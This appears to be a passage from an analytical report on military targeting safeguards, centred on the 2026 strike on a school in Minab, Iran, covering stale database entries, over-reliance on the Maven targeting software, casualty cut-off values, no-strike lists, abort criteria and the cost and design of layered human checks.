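A perfect model would save 600 lives here, and stricter limits would save 4,000. The limits also determine whether better information is useful. If an officer may risk 20 civilians to kill a junior suspect, learning that a house contains ten people instead of five does not stop the strike. Checking again would prevent it only if the check raised the figure above 20 or showed that the suspect was absent or a civilian.

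But the last row is a reason to think the software contributed to the harm. A permissive limit does more damage when it applies to more targets, and Lavender reportedly supplied tens of thousands. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each, so with half-hour reviews the army would have needed about 90 times as many reviewers or would have had to attack far fewer people. A slower process could therefore have saved lives even if the reviewers had never caught a mistake.

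### The strike on the school in Minab

In Minab the casualty limit mattered much less, because planners had listed a school as a military site. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound.

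The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports that Amnesty International examined video and missile remnants and concluded that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, which only US forces use in this war. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, linked the impact to a US strike in testimony to the House of Representatives. The US government had still not acknowledged responsibility by late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

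The school had once been part of the Guard's base, but sources indicate that it had been separate for about nine years or more by the time of the strike. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago, Amnesty dates the separation to 2016 or earlier, and Bloomberg says the new walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls.

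Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local children from Minab, but all were civilians. The school's position beside a base put them at greater risk. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that the location showed how Iran used civilians as shields, but UN investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

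### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of what is public about it comes from Bloomberg, whose sources include officials directly involved in it. They spoke anonymously and said they were restricted in what they could share. They attributed the strike to an accumulation of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The first was the old classification. US records had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and nobody corrected the entry when the school opened. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, so for more than six years the warning did not reach the people who would need it.

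The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image of a football pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school. In the second case, a rule about the age of images might not have helped without someone who knew what to look for.

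In late February officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval arm was near the top of Central Command's list. Staff loaded the Minab site, still under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in previous conflicts, but before the attack on Iran they did much of the work in minutes with Maven.

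Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. If staff believed the software was checking the age of the data, skipping that check themselves would have seemed reasonable, which makes this a likely case of automation bias. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, which may have encouraged the belief, but only one of them may include information on what a particular building is used for.

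No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut most of those jobs and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

### The dispute over Maven's part

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The spokesperson also said there was no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

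In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also attributed the strike to human error, citing sources. The article explains that the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites analysts have already identified. It also cites a Reuters finding that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, pointed to data perhaps more than a decade old. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* he said planners should have checked whether the site was still military and whether civilians were there, but "none of that happened".

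Both explanations can be true, because software can work as its maker intended while staff rely on it for something it was never meant to do. Palantir's statement addresses the claim that Maven malfunctioned, but not the officials' complaint that people at Central Command trusted it too much. That complaint concerns the training and instructions staff received as well as the software.

Accounts of how much the AI chose also vary. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Cooper has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The published accounts also do not show whether Claude ranked this site or whether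 planners would have put it on the first day's list anyway.

### Why the death tolls differ

Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, a figure many later articles repeat. Other early reports gave up to 180. The local prosecutor later listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers and other staff. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Bloomberg reports "more than 150" deaths, including at least 123 children.

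The first totals came out while families were still looking for relatives. One father told the Spanish news agency EFE, in a report carried by ABC Color, that he searched morgues and hospitals for four days before finding his son's remains. The later lists, which sort the dead by category, also differ slightly on who counts as a child and how many parents died.

Some people doubted the early figures because they came only from Iranian sources and because residents spoke of dead boys at what news reports called a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school evidently taught both. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, says there has been no final count. The UN investigators attribute at least 178 deaths to two US strikes, including 22 at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab,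 the same as the prosecutor's total.

### The UN finding and the American reply

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission is a panel of independent experts, not a court. Its findings are not binding, but prosecutors may use them.

The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentional targeting of a school, which is accurate about the building but could mislead, because the mission did not find that planners knew children were inside. It found that the United States was reckless. According to its report, quoted in The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*,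 the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and attacked anyway.

Awareness is the hardest part of that finding to prove. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who did not know about the 2019 warning and thought the software would catch old data. If that is true of everyone who handled the target, the failure looks more like gross carelessness than recklessness. But if a senior officer knew that many of the target folders were years out of date and ordered the strikes without a check, that officer may have been aware of the risk without having heard of this school. The mission attributes awareness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to establish what a particular person knew.

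In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Gabor Rona thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The narrower charge, that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Human Rights Watch (2026) made this charge in March, after the first reports of outdated data. It is easier to support because the building could not move, so obtaining a recent photograph or searching public listings would have been feasible.

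The White House said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported, neither reply addressed the evidence about the school. In June Trump had said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is true, the strike could still have been reckless, as the mission charged.

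The Pentagon says its own investigation is still under way. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months, and in October people familiar with the discussions said Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). CNN found in July that a separate intelligence review had also run late (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the findings were still secret. That week a Tehran court held the first hearing in a civil case in which relatives of the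 dead are seeking compensation from the United States.

### What might have prevented the strike

Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the strike or shown what that officer saw. On the published evidence, the approval was based on a target entry that listed the building as a Guard facility, and every later step in the process relied on that entry. A casualty estimate would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the standard US method leaves out the people inside a target considered purely military.

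Plenty of information could have contradicted the entry, including the analyst's note, commercial satellite images, Iranian business listings and the school's daily routine, with 403 pupils arriving each morning. The United States had access to all of it, and some was already in American files. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, crews had a minute to decide and little other information to consult.

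A better ranking model would probably have made no difference, because it would still have ranked the school as a naval facility. Comparing each entry with recent images and public maps might well have caught the error, and Palantir has added a check of this general kind since the strike. The check would have had to cover fixed targets that people considered settled, where a second look seems least necessary.

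More time would have helped only if staff had used it to look at the site again. The entry had been wrong through years of peacetime, and another week spent matching weapons to targets would not have corrected it. But staff who spent hours on a list instead of minutes would have had more chances to open an image and notice a playground.

Checking the targets again would probably have taken modest effort. If analysts had spent ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent image, the work would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. They could have started with the fixed sites well before the war. Some analysts would have missed the school, and a building can change use without changing its appearance. But the school had a football pitch and painted walls that were visible in satellite images, and an analyst had already noticed the changes.

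## Yes-or-no rules and qualitative checks added to the numbers

Whoever approved the Minab strike could have checked every figure in the target file without finding the mistake, because the figures all depended on the building being listed correctly. Armed forces therefore add two kinds of safeguard to the numbers. A binary safeguard is a yes-or-no rule that stops or escalates a decision regardless of the rest of the analysis, such as the ban on attacking places on the no-strike list. A qualitative safeguard is a check that relies on people's reasoning, such as a lawyer's advice, rather than on a number or threshold.

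### Why a rule can be useful when it ignores the score

A model that labels a building "barracks, 0.97" may have relied on old images, and the commander cannot tell this from the screen. A rule against striking any building that has not been photographed in the past 90 days applies whether the model's score is 0.60 or 0.99.

In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 buildings a 0.97 probability of being a barracks, and 50 of them have no recent image. The model has mislabelled 19 of the 950 buildings with recent images and 11 of the 50 without. It is right about 970 overall, so its score is accurate on average, but no threshold on the score can separate the 50 riskier buildings from the rest. A rule requiring a recent image would delay all 50, including 39 real barracks, which staff can release after a new look.

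Designers could instead feed the age of each image into the model, so that the score fell for those 50 buildings. This would be better than the rule if they had enough verified cases to measure the effect of image age. The rule needs no such data, only a suspicion that old images are dangerous. Investigators can also check afterwards whether staff followed it by looking for a recent image in the file.

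Each yes-or-no rule depends on a fact, such as whether a place is on the list. If that fact comes from the same database as the model's label, an error in the database can make both the rule and the model fail. The table lists the main yes-or-no safeguards in US practice.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who is responsible | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Nobody is reasonably certain that this is the intended target | Everyone involved in the strike, under procedures set by the combatant command | Staff treat an old listing as identification |
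| No-strike list | The place is on the list | The regional commander | A protected place is missing from the list |
| Casualty cut-off value (in US doctrine until 2018) | The casualty estimate exceeds the number | The higher authority that must decide | Many strikes fall just below the number |
| Risk-estimate distance | Friendly troops are inside the distance | The commander of those troops | Someone reports the wrong position |
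| Abort criteria | A condition agreed beforehand arises before impact | The people controlling or carrying out the attack | Nobody notices in time |

### Positive identification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction makes positive identification an inherent responsibility of commanders, observers, attack controllers, weapon operators, intelligence analysts and targeting staff. This gives many people the chance to object, but it also lets a missile crew assume that the analysts identified the target, while the analysts assume that whoever first listed it did.

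Defense One (2026) argues that Central Command failed to validate the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on Minab because the military was finding targets faster than it could verify them. On that view, the pace left nobody enough time to fulfil their duty to identify the target.

A "yes" also doesn't show the evidence behind it. An officer who watched soldiers enter a barracks this morning and one who read an eight-year-old listing can both answer "yes". The rule would be stricter if staff had to add a date and a type of evidence, for example "identified on 27 February from drone video". A commander could then see that an identification relied on a listing from 2016.

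### The no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, embassies, refugee camps, places of worship and dams. The other includes homes, markets, power stations and food stores. Each regional commander approves the list for that region and should appoint one coordinator to manage it.

Adding a place to the list is fairly easy. Allies, other government agencies and outside organisations can report one, even by phone or email. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the checks on its category and other details. If an unverified place is at risk, the command can list it immediately and verify it later.

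Removing a place takes more steps. Someone has to establish that the enemy is using it for military purposes, and only the regional commander, a designated representative or a higher authority may change its status. Staff record the date and reason, and add a second database entry that marks the place as hostile. Forces can skip these steps if they are taking fire from the place, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike cannot wait. A hospital has extra protection under the Geneva Conventions, and normally loses it only after the enemy has ignored a warning.

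The procedure is weaker when a building returns to civilian use. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews but do not require them. If the building shows no sign of reverting after 12 months, commands should work to delete the protected entry and leave only the military one, although analysts should keep the deleted entry under review. A school that soldiers occupied for two years and then left could therefore stay listed as a military site until someone reviewed the entry.

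The most dangerous error in a no-strike list is leaving a protected place off it. Staff start the list by searching the main targeting database, MIDB, for the codes for schools, hospitals and other protected places. If the database has a school under the code for a naval facility, the search misses it. Staff must also check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack, but the target's record comes from the same database. The check can therefore catch a miscoded school only if someone has also entered it as a school.

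Two other rules in the 2015 instruction came close to covering a case like Minab. One requires staff to map protected buildings on a military base as separate facilities and assume they are civilian unless someone confirms otherwise, which helps only if somebody has noticed the school. Under the other, images used for a casualty estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no change in the area. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that this does not set a standard for refreshing the database, so staff could follow the rule, study a recent picture of the surrounding streets and still take the target's function from an old record.

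### The casualty cut-off value

Under the 2015 instruction, the defense secretary or the president could set a casualty cut-off value for an operation, and a regional commander could set one if neither did.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea came from a failed attempt to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A lawyer at Central Command objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten's team believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. At a conference several months later, Central Command set out to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander who expected four deaths under a limit of six could go ahead without a lawyer stopping the strike.

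In this account, the cut-off value first served as permission and later became much more restrictive. It fell from 30 in Iraq in 2003 to zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018 and told Defense Daily that it had found it neither effective nor useful.

Supporters of the cut-off say it restrains commanders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without it, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better under lower limits. He thought commanders who fight from the air often need such a check because they are so far removed from the people below.

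The critics disagree with one another. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond the law and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advises the Dutch group PAX, said that the military does not compare its estimates with the actual deaths, so a limit on the estimates served little purpose.

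Gersten's own experience suggests that referral was sometimes a weak check. During the war against Islamic State he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100", so referral stopped none of the strikes that Gersten took to him. It may still have prevented strikes for which Gersten thought the case too weak to justify a call at night, or prompted staff to find a smaller bomb first. When there was time for a discussion, Gersten said, it took hours.

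Woods's evidence is also hard to interpret. Fewer deaths under a low limit do not show that the limit saved lives, because commanders who set low limits may be more careful in other ways or may be fighting where fewer civilians live. The military could learn more by looking at how its estimates are distributed. If the limit is five and an unusual number of estimates are exactly five, staff are probably adjusting their plans or estimates to meet the limit. They might be choosing smaller weapons, which the limit should encourage, or picking the lowest occupancy figure they can defend.

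Even if every estimate is honest, the cut-off does not limit the total. Take an invented campaign of 1,000 strikes, each with an estimate of 4 casualties, under a cut-off of 5:

1,000 × 4 = 4,000 expected casualties

None of these strikes triggers a referral, but a single strike with an estimate of 6 would. A senior commander might therefore discuss the six casualties but never the 4,000. The limits that Israeli officers described, of 15 or 20 deaths for each junior suspect, create the same problem with larger numbers.

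A second trigger based on the running total would partly solve this. If commanders had to refer the campaign to a higher commander once the total passed 50, the first discussion would come after 13 strikes, when the total reached 52. This would be a policy rule, since the law of proportionality mainly concerns each attack. It could be awkward in a defensive battle, where stopping to explain the total might lead to friendly deaths. The higher commander could then raise the limit, but would have to do so deliberately.

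### Risk-estimate distances for friendly troops

US forces use a different kind of limit when they fire near their own troops. A weapon's risk-estimate distance is the distance at which it has a 0.1 per cent chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier. If troops are closer than that, their commander on the ground must personally accept the risk, usually by giving initials over the radio. The controller passes the initials to the aircrew before the attack.

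The rule gives the decision to strike to the commander whose soldiers could be hurt, and requires a record of who made it. It still allows the strike, because soldiers about to be overrun may well prefer a bomb at 150 metres to no bomb.

For civilians, the first three levels of the collateral damage method use a limit of 10 per cent, which is 100 times the 0.1 per cent limit for troops. The troop limit concerns soldiers who can no longer fight and the civilian limit concerns serious wounds, so the ratio does not mean that planners value a soldier 100 times as much as a civilian. The procedures also differ. A named officer accepts the risk to troops just inside the 0.1 per cent line, but when a civilian is just outside the 10 per cent line, the result counts as low and the analysis stops.

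The distance is only as reliable as the reported positions. In December 2001, near Kandahar, an American air controller changed the battery in his satellite navigation device before a strike. When it restarted, it displayed his position instead of the enemy's, and he passed on those coordinates. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. An accurate table of distances could not have helped, because the aircrew hit the coordinates they had received.

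Armed forces could use the initials for more than friendly troops. For example, an officer could sign and date a statement that a fixed target is still in military use. The officer would then have a reason to check, and investigators would know whom to ask.

### Abort criteria

Abort criteria are conditions, agreed before an attack, that require the people carrying it out to stop. Examples might be a child walking into view or the loss of the video feed. The criteria implement the legal duty to cancel an attack when new facts make it unlawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention aborting only briefly, as one option when threats near the target prevent an aircraft from attacking from the recommended direction. The detailed criteria come from the rules of engagement and the plan for each mission.

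The advantage of yes-or-no rules is that people set them while they have time to think. A crew that has already agreed to stop the strike if anyone enters the courtyard doesn't have to weigh one new arrival against weeks of planning. Crews can sometimes stop a strike very late. For example, a crew guiding a bomb by laser may be able to steer it into open ground in the last seconds before impact.

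The usual difficulty with an abort condition is noticing that it has been met. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the 2021 Kabul strike, found that drone video had shown a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time. Giving one person the sole task of watching for abort conditions would help, because the others are concentrating on the target. When staff attack a fixed building with cruise missiles, however, there may be nobody watching the site.

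*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a similar rule for whole campaigns, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the Minab school, so the information needed to trigger such a rule may exist early.

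A complete pause would also halt strikes on missile launchers that were about to fire, and an enemy could try to trigger a pause with a false report. A narrower rule might achieve most of the benefit. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes only on fixed sites whose use nobody had recently confirmed, and most of those sites would still have been there a day later.

### Checks that depend on judgement

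Yes-or-no rules detect only the conditions that someone has written into them. A person reviewing a target can notice something that no rule mentions, such as a row of child-sized coats by a door. But staff can skip, rush or dispute a person's review more easily than a yes-or-no rule.

Legal advice is the most established of these checks, and Gersten's story about Mullah Omar shows that it can act as a veto in practice. A lawyer can see that the evidence for a target is thin or that planners have ignored a safer option, but one who reads only the target folder is unlikely to discover errors in it. The most useful question may be the factual one of when somebody last confirmed what the building is for.

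In an adversarial review, someone has the job of arguing against the strike. After the Kabul investigation, Said recommended stronger measures against confirmation bias, which had led analysts to fit what they saw to what they expected. A reviewer who has not spent eight hours following the car may find it easier to suggest an innocent explanation, such as that the driver is delivering water. The usual weakness is that the review becomes a formality, especially if the reviewer works for the person who wants the strike and has never stopped one.

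It is unclear whether Central Command asked intelligence agencies to vet the Minab target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This check is optional, but a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign.

The duty to tell the commander about assumptions and uncertainties covers only the techniques that staff used to reduce an estimate, not the identity of the target. Staff could explain why a delayed fuse will contain the blast without mentioning that the target's identification as a barracks comes from a ten-year-old entry.

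A good statement is specific enough for the commander to act on. A commander who reads "We assume that this is still a barracks, and nobody has checked since 2016" can have someone check. "Estimates are subject to uncertainty" is so general that it could appear on every slide, and people would soon stop reading it.

Commanders can combine the two kinds of safeguard by making a review compulsory without prescribing its result. For example, a rule could bar a strike on a fixed site until someone outside the planning team has looked at a recent image and signed a short opinion. Staff could not skip the review to save time, and the reviewer could still raise any concern.

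### The Army's risk matrix

The US Army's manual on risk management, ATP 5-19, has staff rate each hazard in words. They choose one of five probabilities, from unlikely to frequent, and one of four severities, from negligible to catastrophic. A matrix converts each pair into an overall risk level.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
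| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Staff then choose measures to reduce each risk and rate it again. The remaining level of risk determines how senior an officer must be to accept it, so the matrix also works as a yes-or-no safeguard.

Critics complain, with reason, that a general learns little from the result. Suppose that staff see an unlikely but catastrophic risk that a target is really a school, and an occasional, moderate risk that a supply truck will crash on the way to the launch site. Both are rated "medium", so the general cannot tell from the rating whether staff need to check a building again or a driver needs to slow down.

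The choice of label can also affect the decision. Rating the chance of a catastrophe as "unlikely" instead of "seldom" lowers the risk level from high to medium, which may allow a more junior officer to approve the operation. Two officers acting in good faith could easily disagree about which word fits a 3 per cent chance.

The method is still useful because it makes staff write down each hazard, what they will do about it and who will do it. A general learns much more from that list than from the overall level alone. For the possible school, the useful entry would be "building may have changed use; analyst to compare with a new image by 18:00".

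### The US civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon built its largest set of qualitative checks after the Kabul strike. It published an action plan in 2022 and made the policy permanent in December 2023 with DoDI 3000.17, an instruction on civilian harm mitigation and response. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction on the same subject for the joint force, CJCSI 5840.01. Congress separately required the Pentagon to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

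The programme placed specialists in military commands so that concern for civilians would not depend on one commander's interest. Before a strike, they could map the civilian surroundings, assess who was likely to be there and suggest less risky options, according to the Los Angeles Times. After a strike, they helped assess reports of harm. Garlasco told Defense Daily in 2021 that this kind of work had replaced the casualty cut-off value. Such work can cover many more questions than a single number, but it needs staff.

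The programme also has a military rationale. ProPublica describes the "insurgent math" of a former commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, who reckoned that each innocent death creates at least ten new enemies. The ratio is more a warning than a measurement, but the reasoning behind it explains why some officers see protecting civilians as part of winning.

Hegseth then dismantled most of the units. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that staff across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

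It is hard to establish how many strikes the missing staff would have changed, and the Minab case does not answer that question. But in the last few days before the war, one person could not have reviewed most of the first day's 1,000 targets, even at ten minutes each.

### When several checks depend on one database

The school got through more than one human check. According to Semafor, military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, and reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision system to compare satellite images in detail. But reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

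A simple sum shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20 wrong targets go through three checks, and that each check catches 80 per cent of mistakes and misses 20 per cent. These numbers are invented. If the checks are independent, the number of wrong targets that get through is:

20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16

In about six campaigns of this kind, forces would expect to hit one wrong target. Now suppose that half of the mistakes are in a database that all three checks rely on, so that none of the checks can catch them:

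10 + (10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 10.08

About 10 wrong targets get through instead of 0.16, although the staff have done the same amount of work. A fourth check that used the same database would reduce the total only from 10.08 to about 10.02. Suppose instead that staff replaced one of the three with a check of recent images that caught 80 per cent of all the mistakes, including those in the database. The total would then be:

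(10 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 2.08

When commanders add a check, they should ask where its information comes from before asking how often it succeeds, because a less accurate reviewer with a new photograph can prevent more mistakes than an excellent reviewer with only the old file.

The MIDB database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, The Decoder reports. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out longstanding deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

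After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

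The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because a business directory or a school's website does not depend on MIDB. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the checks missed.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school, someone has to change the record, or the same mistake may reappear when another headquarters uses the database. Staff could also start to rely too much on the new check. Even before Maven had this function, some people at Central Command expected it to catch stale data, and they may now be even less inclined to look for themselves. A target may lack a flag only because the software found no public information about it.

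### What the extra layers cost

Every check takes time and sometimes stops a good strike. Suppose that the 20 wrong targets are among 1,000, and that each of the three checks also stops 5 per cent of the right targets by mistake. If those mistakes are independent, about 840 of the 980 right targets get through and 140 do not:

980 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 840

Clearing the 140 at half an hour each would take 70 hours of staff time. Some targets would move in the meantime, as Mullah Omar did. Deptula's objection that restraint gives the enemy time is therefore fair, particularly when the enemy is using that time to attack a town.

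But the time these checks take varies greatly between targets. Staff can check fixed buildings months before a war and again the day before a strike. A lawyer and an image analyst can also work on the same target at the same time. Three ten-minute checks take ten minutes in parallel instead of thirty in sequence. Nobody could mistake a missile launcher in the open for a school, so a commander might reasonably drop the building check for that target and keep the check for people nearby.

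War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calls for a redesign of oversight. The calculations above suggest starting with checks that repeat each other's information. A command that is short of time would lose little by dropping one of these, and could use the time saved for a check that draws on a new source.

Another objection is that layers of checks spread responsibility. If six people sign a target folder, each can assume that the other five have looked carefully, and after a disaster each can blame the others. Adding a seventh signature could make all of them less careful. This is a real risk with positive identification, because nearly everybody is responsible for it.

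The rule for friendly troops avoids much of this problem, because one commander accepts one stated risk. Other checks could work the same way. An image analyst would sign only for the building's present use, a lawyer for the legal advice and a casualty analyst for the estimate, each giving a date and a source. The commander would still have to approve the strike separately, after seeing which questions nobody could answer.
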